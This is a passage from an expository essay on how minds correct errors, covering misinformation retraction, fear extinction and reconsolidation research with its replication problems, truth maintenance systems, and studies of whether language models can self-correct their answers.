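If so, bringing the old claim and its correction to mind together should help. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026) reports that an explicit reminder of the original claim significantly reduced its influence, and that people also remembered the original cause, the alternative and the retraction better. This counts against the worry that repeating a false claim to correct it makes people believe it more. General warnings are less reliable. Misinformation can still influence people who know in advance that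 it tends to linger, although "inoculating" them, a more elaborate kind of preparation, has reduced this influence.

The effect may also depend on what the claim is about, and some retracted claims may have no lasting influence. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) studied impressions of people instead of explanations of events. An earlier study had found no continued influence on such impressions in four experiments. The 2025 paper's three experiments, which used a task closer to the warehouse design, left the evidence mixed.

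### Confident errors are often easier to correct

In 2001, Butterfield and Metcalfe found that people were more likely to correct wrong answers to factual questions when they had been sure of them, although the earlier results might suggest that the firmest beliefs are the hardest to change. They observed this *hypercorrection effect* by having people answer general-knowledge questions, rate their confidence, see the right answers and later take the test again.

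*Memory and truth* (2019) reports the effect again in 24 people. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between confidence in a wrong answer and later giving the right one was 0.26. When the researchers instead gave false feedback after a wrong answer, the correlation between confidence and learning the false answer was 0.40. People therefore seem to replace a confident error with whatever answer they are given, true or false. When people had been right and received false feedback, their confidence did not reliably predict whether they adopted the false answer, but the experiment was too small to show that this case differs from the others.

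Surprise probably contributes to hypercorrection, but the ordinary update rule can't explain the effect. If one wrong belief has a strength of 0.9 and another 0.3, and feedback halves both, the stronger belief falls by more but still ends at 0.45, compared with 0.15 for the weaker one. The confident error should therefore remain harder to get rid of. To produce hypercorrection, surprise has to make people learn faster, for instance by making them pay more attention to the answer.

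Two other differences from the warehouse story make correction easier in the quiz. People receive a new answer as feedback, and they later answer the same question again. After a retraction, they may know only that something is false, and they are tested on its consequences. A woman who was certain her train left at 11:40 might be startled by the timetable and remember 11:20 for years. But if she had already told her sister to collect her at the other end at 12:10, she might forget to change that plan.

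Hypercorrection requires feedback, and confidence can keep people from getting it. Someone who is sure when her train leaves, for example, has no reason to check the timetable.

### What an executive could do about it

A central executive would be most useful when a person still holds a belief after the claim behind it has been corrected, because she already has the correction in memory. The executive could keep the correction active while she reviews what she concluded from the old claim, much as the reminders did for readers. She would still have to work out which of her conclusions depended on that claim, and attention alone doesn't solve this credit assignment problem.

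With unequal learning, a person sees the evidence but changes her estimate too little. If she recorded every result, fifty wins in a hundred tries would show her that an estimate of 0.75 is too high. This would correct her estimate but not her learning rates, so she would misjudge the next option she tried in the same way. She would also need a reason to start recording, and she tends to discount the failures that might give her one.

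Avoidance removes the signals that the executive responds to. Once the cat stays away from stoves, nothing turns out worse than it expected, so there is no prediction error. If it no longer feels drawn to the stove, there is no conflict between responses either. A central decider would have the same problem. It could order another try, but it would have the option recorded as bad, and each time it avoided the option, it would learn nothing new about it. The same would be true of an artificial agent that had stored a note that a tool doesn't work.

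A rule that doesn't depend on the estimate, such as retrying every rejected option from time to time, could help. In the example with the safe option worth 0.5, twenty extra tries of the risky one would gain 2 points on average if it yields a point 60% of the time, and lose 2 if it does so 40% of the time. The agent can't know in advance which case it faces. A mind with many competing processes might retry options without any rule, whenever a weaker process happened to win, but it would also retry some that are still harmful.

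## Blocking a learned response or changing what was learned

Suppose the cat that burned itself tries a stove again, finds it cold, and after a few more tries sits on stoves without hesitation. Its old fear may be gone, or it may still be stored while newer learning blocks it. The cat would look equally calm either way. Memory researchers have spent decades trying to tell these cases apart, mostly by studying fear, which is quick to teach and easy to measure.

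### Fears that come back

To teach a rat to fear a tone, experimenters play it just before an electric shock. If they then play the tone many times without the shock, the fear fades, which they call *extinction*. Exposure therapy probably works in much the same way, as when someone with a phobia of spiders spends time near them until they no longer frighten him.

After extinction, the rat's fear can return without any new pairing of tone and shock. *The computational nature of memory modification* explains that this is why most researchers now reject the simplest explanation of extinction, that the rat unlearns the fear. The Rescorla–Wagner model, which uses the same kind of update rule as the models of reward learning, predicts that extinction will erase the association, because each tone without a shock weakens it by a fixed proportion. If that proportion is 30%, a fear of 0.9 falls to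 0.63 after one tone, 0.44 after two, and about 0.03 after ten.

Extinguished fear returns in at least three ways, which Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) define in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*. In *spontaneous recovery*, it returns with time, and most experiments test for this after about a day. In *reinstatement*, it returns after the animal receives a shock with no tone. In *renewal*, it returns when the animal hears the tone in a different place from where extinction took place.

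In the usual renewal experiment, an animal learns a fear in one place, loses it in a second, and shows it again on returning to the first. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* notes that the fear also returns in a third place, where nothing has happened to the animal, so renewal can't be due only to the first place being frightening. The animal's learning about safety seems to depend more on place than its fear does.

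The psychologist Mark Bouton concluded that extinction creates a second memory, which competes with the first. As a rough sketch, let *F* be the strength of the fear memory, *S* the strength of the safety memory, and *c* the share of the safety memory that comes to mind in the present situation. The animal's fear is then

*F* − *cS*.

Suppose *F* is 0.9 and *S* is 0.85. Where extinction took place, *c* is 1 and the fear is only 0.05. In a new place, *c* might be 0.3, which gives a fear of about 0.65 with *F* and *S* unchanged. Bouton treated spontaneous recovery as a kind of renewal, because the passage of time also changes the situation. On his account, extinction works like one of Minsky's censors, a learned block that leaves the source of the fear in place.

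Extinction may also weaken the original memory. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* points out that fear usually returns only in part, and that extinction changes synapses, the connections between neurons, in ways that look like a weakening of the fear memory. The partial return alone is not strong evidence, since the formula predicts it whenever *c* is above zero. The synaptic changes are better evidence that extinction combines some revision with a veto.

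### Memories that come loose

In 1968, Misanin, Miller and Lewis reminded rats of something they had learned to fear and immediately passed an electric current through their brains. The rats later showed no fear of it. In *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval* (2000), Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux reported a more specific way to produce this effect. They taught rats to fear a tone and played it again a day later. They then injected anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins, into the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. In later tests, the rats showed much less fear of the tone.

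The drug had no such effect on rats that had not just heard the tone, or when the researchers waited six hours to inject it. So it had not simply made the rats unable to feel fear. It also worked when the memory was two weeks old, long after the brain should have finished storing it. The usual explanation is *reconsolidation*:

1. Remembering makes a stored memory unstable.
2. For a few hours, the brain has to make new proteins to stabilise it again.
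3. Anything that interferes during this period can weaken the memory or change its content.

Some psychologists, including David Riccio, argue instead that the treatment leaves the memory intact but makes it hard to retrieve. If they are right, the treatment greatly reduces fear without changing what was learned.

Anisomycin is too toxic to give to patients, so researchers looked for a way to use the unstable period without the drug. Marie Monfils and colleagues (2009) played rats the tone once as a reminder, then carried out extinction within six hours. The fear did not return with time, in a new place, or after shocks. They proposed that the rats had incorporated the new information into the original memory instead of forming a competing one.

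Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported a similar result in people in 2010. On the first day, participants saw a blue square and a yellow square, and one of the two came with a mild shock to the wrist 37.5% of the time. On the second day, they saw both squares repeatedly without shocks. One group had seen the shock-paired square once ten minutes earlier, another had seen it six hours earlier, and a third had received no reminder. On the third day, the fear had returned in every group except the ten-minute group. Some participants were tested again a year later, and shocks revived the fear in the other groups but not in the ten-minute group.

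The procedure is puzzling because the first tone or square in ordinary extinction is also a reminder. Schiller's procedure differs only in the ten-minute pause that follows it. If a reminder opens the memory to change, it isn't obvious why ordinary extinction so often leaves the fear intact.

### The replication record

In *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020) repeated the two most important conditions with 62 people in each. They measured fear by how much more people sweated at the shock-paired square than at the other one, on a scale where 1 is a person's average response to the shock itself. At the end of extinction, the difference was 0.01 in both groups. The next day, it was 0.22 in people who had received the reminder and 0.17 in those who hadn't. Shocks without a square then revived the fear by almost the same amount in both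 groups. The reminder made no detectable difference, although the sample was large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting the average benefit found in earlier human studies.

The attempt also exposed a problem in the original study. Researchers in this field usually exclude people who never learned the fear or never lost it, since they can't show whether it returns. When Chalkia and colleagues applied the criteria that Schiller's team had published, they had to exclude far more people than the team had reported excluding. Schiller's team had instead decided whom to exclude by looking over participants' responses during the study. The team published corrected criteria in 2018, but these still did not match its decisions about twelve people.

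Such decisions can create a difference between groups without anyone intending it. In *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*, Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) reanalysed the original data. With the same exclusions, they could mostly reproduce the main experiment's results. When they instead applied any consistent exclusion rule, fear returned to a very similar degree with and without the reminder.

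Other experiments have given mixed results. Chalkia and colleagues count *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation* (Oyarzún, Lopez-Barroso and colleagues, 2012), which used unpleasant sounds, as a success. But two studies by Kindt and Soeter that used pictures of spiders failed. *Are fear memories erasable?* describes this as a challenge for treating phobias, because people with phobias are more likely to fear things like spiders than coloured squares. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow and colleagues found a small to moderate benefit for human fear but no significant benefit for fear in animals, where the effect was first reported. Smaller studies also tended to find larger effects, possibly because small studies that found no effect were less likely to be published.

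Drugs have a similar record. A laboratory in Amsterdam found in several studies that propranolol, which blocks some effects of adrenaline, removed learned fear when people took it around the time of a reminder. The same laboratory then failed to find the effect in 44 people (Bos, Beckers and Kindt, *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, 2014). It also failed to repeat another of its own results (*Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, 2022). Trials of propranolol in patients with post-traumatic stress disorder have had mixed outcomes, according to *Mapping memory at scale* (2026).

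Defenders of reconsolidation can reply that a reminder doesn't always make a memory unstable. The reminder may have to be the right length, for instance, and very strong memories may be harder to destabilize. This is plausible, and most failed attempts did use different procedures from Schiller's. But unless researchers can tell in advance whether a reminder has worked, defenders can explain away any failure this way. The reply also doesn't explain why a close repetition of the original experiment failed.

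More recent work suggests that a reminder might reduce fear without changing the fear memory. In *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* (2025), a reminder before extinction kept fear from returning shortly afterwards. This short-term effect disappeared when magnetic pulses disrupted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that helps control attention and memory. A reduction in fear that needs continuing control looks more like blocking the response than changing what was learned. But a reviewer objected that the paper doesn't explain why a reminder should improve suppression, or why the suppression should extend to signals that were not part of the reminder.

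The experiments on rats make it likely that recall can open some memories to change. There is much less evidence that a reminder followed by extinction rewrites fear memories in people.

### Therapy as rewriting

In *Unlocking the Emotional Brain* (2012), Bruce Ecker, Robin Ticic and Laurel Hulley base a theory of psychotherapy on reconsolidation. They argue that many symptoms come from emotional beliefs people learned without noticing. Telling someone that such a belief is irrational only gives her a competing belief that she has to keep applying. They claim that therapy has lasting effects when it rewrites the old belief.

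One of their patients, Richard, had good ideas in meetings but was too anxious to voice them. His father had talked constantly and everyone disliked him for it, and Richard seemed to have learned that people would hate him too if he spoke up. Discovering this did not reduce his anxiety. His therapist then took him through the following steps:

1. Richard put the belief into words and let himself feel how convincing it was.
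2. He recalled an experience that contradicted it. He had once kept an idea to himself, and a colleague had suggested the same thing and received praise.
3. He held the belief and the experience in mind together, several times over.

Afterwards, Richard said that the old belief no longer troubled him. According to the theory, the belief had changed, so he didn't need to suppress it. But someone who has just completed a successful extinction session might say the same, and a single case can't show what would have happened with a different therapy.

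The theory could also be right that learned beliefs can be rewritten, even if reconsolidation isn't the mechanism. If people store beliefs in separate fragments, Richard could have held the belief about speaking for years without connecting it to his memory of the meeting. Bringing the two together might have led him to revise the belief, as people ordinarily do when they notice a contradiction. The failed replications therefore undermine the theory's biological support more than its advice to therapists.

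Lane, Ryan and colleagues (2015), in *Memory reconsolidation, emotional arousal, and the process of change in psychotherapy*, made a similar claim about many kinds of therapy. Critics replied in the same journal, and several of their objections also apply to Ecker's theory. Moyal and colleagues pointed out that most people with a specific phobia cannot recall any event that caused it, so there may be no such memory for therapy to reactivate. They suggested that patients instead learn better ways to regulate their emotions, such as reinterpreting what happens to them. Patihis warned that rats' memories of shocks may be a poor guide to people's memories of their lives. The rodent research is also inconsistent. Spanagel and Bohus counted more than 50 studies of drugs that block protein synthesis, and in about 20 the drugs did not disrupt reconsolidation.

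Another objection is that people with post-traumatic stress disorder repeatedly relive their memories without getting better, so reactivation can't be enough. Ecker's theory accounts for this because it also requires an experience that contradicts the memory. But the theory then has to explain how the patient finds such an experience and sees why it matters.

Pascual-Leone and Pascual-Leone (2015), in *Memory reconsolidation keeps track of emotional changes*, argue that changing a learned emotional response takes "complex executive problem solving". They compare reconsolidation to moving a bookmark, which marks progress through a story but doesn't explain how the story is written. Their commentary on Lane and colleagues' article cites an experiment in which some trauma survivors wrote about their own trauma and others about an invented one. Both groups improved by similar amounts, and more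 than a control group. Working on one's own painful memory therefore gave no advantage, although the invented stories may have brought similar memories to mind.

Richard's therapy required a good deal of executive control. He had to keep a frightening belief active without avoiding it, and hold an incompatible memory alongside it. The therapist did some of this for him by choosing when to bring the two together. No central decider had to pronounce the belief false, but the conflict with the memory could change the belief only once something had brought them together, which is a task for an executive.

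### Keeping a record of reasons

Richard may have drawn other conclusions from his belief, such as that he should never apply for a job that involved giving talks. He could lose the belief and keep the conclusion, much as people keep what they inferred from a news report after someone retracts it. Programs that reason from assumptions face the same problem. Jon Doyle, a computer scientist at MIT, described a solution in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), which was to store the reasons for each belief along with the belief.

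In Doyle's system, a reason can require that certain other beliefs be present, and can also require that certain beliefs be absent. A belief is *in* if at least one of its reasons currently holds, and *out* if none does. The woman at the party might have three beliefs about her journey home:

| Belief | Recorded reason |
|---|---|
| A. The last train leaves at 11:40 | The stranger said so, and she has seen no timetable that contradicts him |
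| B. She will arrive at 12:10 | A, and the journey takes 30 minutes |
| C. Her sister should meet her at 12:10 | B |

When she reads on a timetable that the last train leaves at 11:20, the reason for A no longer holds, so A goes out. B loses its only reason and goes out too, followed by C, without a central decider having to review her beliefs one by one. Her belief that the journey takes 30 minutes stays in because it didn't depend on A, and she can use it to work out that she will now arrive at 11:50.

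A belief goes out only when it has lost all its reasons. If her sister works late and can't reach the station before 12:10, C has a second reason and stays in.

Beliefs can also support one another in a circle. The woman could reason backwards that a train arriving at 12:10 after a 30-minute journey must leave at 11:40. If that counted as a reason for A, then A and B would support each other, and she would still believe both after reading the timetable. Doyle's system avoids this by requiring each belief to have a chain of reasons that doesn't lead back to the belief itself.

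If she had stored the three beliefs without their reasons, removing A would leave B and C unchanged. She would catch the 11:20 and wait twenty minutes for her sister. The following week, she might remember arranging to meet at 12:10 and infer that the last train leaves at 11:40, which would restore the error she had corrected. She could prevent this by discarding every belief that might have depended on A, but she would lose correct ones too, perhaps including how long the journey takes.

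People seem to lose track of the reasons for their beliefs. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people rarely record these reasons, because doing so would clutter their memories with details they will almost never need. His view fits experiments in which people kept a high opinion of their own ability after learning that their test scores were false.

Even complete records would not show which beliefs are true. If the timetable is misprinted, the system will withdraw a correct belief as readily as a false one. It can trace a contradiction back to the assumptions behind it, but when there are several, it can't tell from the records which one to give up. The records make credit assignment easier by narrowing down the assumptions that could be wrong, but they don't solve it.

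Doyle's system also keeps a belief that goes out, along with its reasons, so that A can return if the timetable turns out to be last year's. Extinction leaves the old item in storage too, but an extinguished fear can return simply because the animal has moved to another room, whereas A stays out for every purpose until its reasons change. Removing an error therefore doesn't require destroying every trace of it, provided that nothing still uses it.

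### How to tell a blocked error from a removed one

Researchers cannot read the reasons for a belief in a person's brain, so they have to infer from behaviour whether an error is still active. *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans* explains that the standard method is to try to bring the old response back. The response should return if new learning was only inhibiting it, but not if the original memory has changed.

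The same approach could work for the girl who subtracted the smaller digit from the larger. Suppose that after a lesson on borrowing, she gets every problem right on Friday's worksheet.

| Test | If the old method is only blocked | If it has been removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until after the summer holiday | It may return | It stays away |
| Set the sums in a shop instead of a classroom | It may return | It stays away |
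| Make her hurry, or distract her | It may return | She may make slips, but without the old pattern |
| Teach her the old method again | She relearns it quickly | She takes about as long as a beginner |

Her exact answers matter in the first three tests. If she writes 57 for 81 − 38 and makes the same kind of error on other sums that need borrowing, the old method has probably survived. Varied errors would suggest that she is out of practice. The last test can reveal a memory that no longer shows in ordinary behaviour. *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders* (2026) describes the equivalent for fear. After ordinary extinction, a single new shock should produce much more fear than the first shock did, because it revives what the animal had already learned. But the girl might also relearn quickly because she has become better at arithmetic, so the test would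 need to compare her with a child of similar ability who had never used the method.

If a student's error returns, and she hasn't relearned it from a classmate, it was never fully removed. If it doesn't return, it may have been removed or only blocked. Suppose a block has a 0.2 probability of failing on each test, independently of the others. It would hold through ten tests in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A teacher who initially considered blocking and removal equally likely should then be about 90% confident that the error was gone. But ten similar worksheets in the same classroom are not independent tests, because a block that depends on the classroom might never fail there. Varied tests would give much better evidence, both to the teacher and to anyone checking whether a neural network has unlearned something.

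A partial return of fear is the hardest result to interpret. If fear measures 100 before extinction, 10 just after it and 60 later, the original memory may have lost 40% of its strength, or it may be intact but still partly inhibited. Testing in more places could help, because fear should rise further where the inhibition is weaker. If it exceeds 60 anywhere without new shocks, more of the original memory has survived than the first test suggested.

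## Can language models catch errors in their own answers?

When a user asks a language model to check its answer, the model processes the question and its first answer together and writes a second answer. If the model has something like a central executive, which can interrupt one task and start a check, the second answer should on average be better than the first. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) called it *intrinsic self-correction* when a model revises its own answer with no new information from outside. They also asked why a model that can correct an answer doesn't give the right one in the first place.

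Language models may be able to catch some of their own errors partly because checking is sometimes easier than answering. A girl who can't borrow when subtracting can still check her answer by adding. But checking can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

### When a second look pays

Let *a* be the model's accuracy before the review, *k* the share of right answers it keeps, and *f* the share of wrong answers it fixes. Its new accuracy is

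*ak* + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Suppose a model gets 80 questions out of 100 right. When it reviews its answers, it spoils 5% of the right ones and fixes 15% of the wrong ones. It loses four right answers and gains three, so its accuracy falls to 79%, even though it was three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

To break even, the model has to fix a share of its wrong answers equal to

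*a*(1 − *k*)/(1 − *a*).

A model that starts with 80% of its answers right and changes 5% of those to wrong ones during review must fix 20% of its wrong answers to break even (0.8 × 0.05/0.2). If it makes right answers wrong at the same rate, a model that starts at 50% needs to fix 5% of its wrong answers, and one that starts at 95% needs to fix 95%. An accurate model therefore gains from a review only if it almost never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

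### Early failures

Huang and colleagues found that models usually became less accurate when asked to review their own answers. On a sample of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review, perhaps because the wrong options looked relevant and the request to review pushed it towards one of them.

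Earlier studies had reported gains, but some had used the known correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This prevents the model from changing any right answer to a wrong one, so *k* is 1 and its accuracy can't fall. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with this help, but fell slightly without it.

Other gains came from a poor first prompt. On one writing task, the request to revise explained the requirements better than the original request had. When Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full requirements in the first request, the model scored 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after.

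Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone let models correct themselves on general tasks. Self-correction worked when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, or had been trained extensively in correction. They thought the main difficulty was producing useful feedback rather than revising an answer in response to it.

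### Tasks that are easy to check

More recent models do benefit from reviewing their answers on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models or model families on logic problems, hard reasoning questions and word games. Accuracy improved most on SAT, a problem in which the model has to assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. For "(A or B) and (not A or C)", one solution is to make A and C true. Finding a solution to a long formula can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the brackets one at a time.

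The study reports enough data to do the calculation above for real models. The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed | Fixes needed to break even | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 6.1% | 49.7% | 3.2% | 65.0% |
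| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 37.9% | 19.6% | 20.4% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25.0% | 18.3% | 85.1% |

How well a model reviews its own answers depends heavily on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its right answers to wrong ones on SAT, but it did so with more than a third of them on BBEH. Gemini 3 Pro Preview fixed a quarter of its wrong answers on BBEH but gained only about one percentage point, because it also changed some of its many right answers to wrong ones.

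Within BBEH, models gained more on tasks whose answers were easier to verify, although two other language models rated how easy each task was to verify. When an answer is hard to verify, revising it can lower the score, as happened in the word game Codenames. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a teammate to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

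These results fit the earlier point that a check works best when it doesn't repeat the method that produced the answer. They are weaker evidence that models have a general ability to judge themselves. Stav and colleagues compared the second answer only with the first, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. Huang and colleagues had found that extra computation can matter more than criticism. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated one another and produced nine responses in total, they got 83.0% of maths problems right, while a simple vote among nine separate answers got 88.2%.

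### Noticing, locating and repairing

To correct an answer deliberately, a model has to detect that something is wrong, find the faulty step and repair it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tried to measure these abilities separately. Three models each solved 500 maths problems, and Li then tested each model on the problems it had got wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with the model's own hint |
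|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected more answers than it recognised as wrong. It may have tried the problems again and sometimes reached the right answer without identifying the original error. If so, correction doesn't always depend on a monitor that detects the error.

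The high detection rate for GPT-3.5 is hard to interpret because Li didn't report how often it called right answers wrong. A model that rejected everything would detect every error. Li also didn't measure how many right answers the models would change to wrong ones. GPT-3.5 corrected 45 wrong answers, so reviewing the whole set would leave its score unchanged if it also spoiled 45 of its 332 right answers. DeepSeek-Chat corrected only five, so spoiling five of its 470 right answers would cancel the gain.

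Li concluded that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. This is plausible, since easy errors are the first to disappear as models improve. But the conclusion rests on five corrections out of 30 for the strongest model, and the models classified their own errors by type. Hints about where the error was helped DeepSeek-Chat, as the table shows, although Li claimed that they hurt every model.

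The hints came from the models, and Li didn't score whether they pointed to the right step, so the study doesn't establish how well models can locate their errors. Tyen and colleagues had earlier found that models could repair an error when told where it was, but couldn't find it themselves.

All three of Li's models are old, and their detection rates are probably a poor guide to those of current models. The missing measurements would be a problem in a study of any model.

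### The same error in someone else's words

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know the right answer, or because nothing prompts it to use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds, "The answer is 3," and the model corrects the user. When Tsui instead inserted that sentence at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue, it left the mistake uncorrected.

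Tsui defined the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply)/(accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message, but only 28% of the time when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average blind spot across fourteen open models with no special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

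Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. The word contains no information about the right answer, so the models must already have been able to reach it. In terms of the supervisory attentional system, "Wait" seems to favour a routine for rechecking over the routine for carrying on, which is otherwise selected.

These errors are slips by the definition used for people, since the models had the right knowledge and didn't apply it. But the failure to recheck looks learned. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in the examples that developers use to train models. Most examples in several ordinary collections contained none, while the typical example in two collections written by reasoning models contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, its blind spot shrank by 76%.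 Almost none of those examples were about maths, although the tests mostly were, so the model had probably learned a general habit of rechecking.

Adding "Wait" changes one reply, while the extra training changes the model's weights and so affects later replies too. Because the benchmark contains only wrong answers, a model that always treated its answers as wrong would do well on it, and the results don't show how often either method would make right answers wrong.

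An inserted error also differs from one that a model makes itself. Tsui therefore collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, which they had overlooked in their own answers despite being able to catch them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, so the 64.5% figure is not an estimate of how often models in everyday use miss errors they could correct.

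### Training a model to revise

Since the early studies, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, partly by *reinforcement learning*, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. A common version works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the reasoning that led to right answers becomes more likely.

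A solution in which the model makes an error, then detects and corrects it, can receive the same reward as one with no errors. The model can therefore learn to revise without anyone marking the step where the error occurred.

Tsui found that such reasoning models had small blind spots, and sometimes negative ones. A negative blind spot means that a model corrected errors in its own replies more often than the same errors in a user's message. The Qwen3 models allow a direct comparison because the same weights can run with or without extended reasoning. With an error inserted in its reply, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time without extended reasoning and 84.3% of the time with it. Adding "Wait" raised the rate without extended reasoning to 86.8%. The model could evidently correct most of these errors without extended reasoning, but it rarely did so unless prompted.

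This training changes what counts as a model correcting itself. A reasoning model gets no outside information when it revises an answer, but it has learned to revise from many comparisons with known answers. The outside check that Kamoi and colleagues found so useful now happens during training. If the answer key contained a consistent mistake, the same training could teach the model to revise right answers into wrong ones.

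A reasoning model that already rechecks its work should gain less from being asked to check again. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported only marginal gains for such models in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* But much of their evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3, which they classed as a reasoning model but Tsui treated as an ordinary one. The reasoning model QwQ-32B improved considerably on most of their tests.

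### Correcting an error without mentioning it

A model can also reach the right answer while leaving a false statement in its reasoning. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to look for mistakes. In other conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a calculator's output, or a block labelled as memory. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

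The new label made a large difference. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the false arithmetic when it appeared only in the model's reasoning, but rejected it 86.7% of the time when it also appeared as a memory. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the best label produced a significant increase, ranging from 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning barely helped, so the improvement came mostly from the label rather than the repetition.

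However, the labels did not significantly change the models' final answers. Models often worked out the right answer again without mentioning the false claim. If an agent keeps a record of its reasoning, an uncorrected claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 may not matter to a user who only wants the answer, but a later step or another agent might use it.

General warnings did not have the same effect. One of the models, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected the false claim 16.7% of the time when asked to audit its reasoning, but only 3.3% of the time when told that its previous thoughts might contain errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model needs a specific claim to respond to. A central decider with access to every candidate belief should be able to reject a claim without someone first moving it into a different box. Still, the experiment doesn't rule out a central decider, because one might exist and trust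 the model's own reasoning too much.

These effect sizes may not generalize. Each combination used only 30 tasks, and Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which the model had failed to correct the error without being asked to look for it. The benefit was smaller or absent in models that already did well. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rejected the false claim in every trial, though each condition had only 10 to 13 trials.

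### Do these results apply to current models?

Tsui found little of the blind spot in earlier reasoning models, so the findings from ordinary models can't be applied directly to current models that reason at length. The newest model in these tests of correction is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, tested by Stav and colleagues. The arithmetic applies to any model, but researchers would have to measure the rates again for newer ones.

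Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested how well more recent models judge their own accuracy, an ability that could help them decide which answers to revise. Six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to match three short exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, and stated how confident they were. Five of the six were no more accurate when they were more confident, and in some cases they were less accurate.

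After learning the right answers, one model attributed its errors to its own stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations. It was also the least accurate and most confident of the six models when it first saw the answers without any context. Its explanations may have been correct, but explaining an error well afterward is not evidence that the model could have caught it beforehand. Kornblith raised a similar worry about people who trust their own reflection.

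The study used only three texts, which Lee chose because the youngest writer sounded the oldest, and it didn't ask the models to revise their answers. It shows that stated confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy even in recent models, but not that these models are poor at correcting maths or code.

### A workspace inside Claude?

So far the evidence concerns what models write, but researchers can also look inside them for something like a central decider. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, reports a possible counterpart to the brain's global workspace, which broadcasts a few pieces of information to many specialised processes. The paper compares this counterpart to the brain activity that people can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning.

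A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces patterns of numbers, called activations, that later layers use. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes a search for the activations that a model is "poised to verbalize". The full paper is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures how each activation affects the model's eventual output and averages the effect over many contexts. For instance, if a small increase in one activation raised the chance of "train" by four percentage points in one context and two in another, its average effect would be three percentage points.

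The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places it within a band of the model's intermediate layers. On the workspace interpretation, the model can report the contents of the J-space and reason flexibly with them, while most of its processing happens automatically outside it.

The method guarantees part of this result, because a tool that looks for activations that tend to affect a model's words will find contents that the model can put into words. Other tests are needed to show that the model also uses these contents in deliberate reasoning. Averaging over contexts could also hide an activation that makes a word more likely in one situation and less likely in another.

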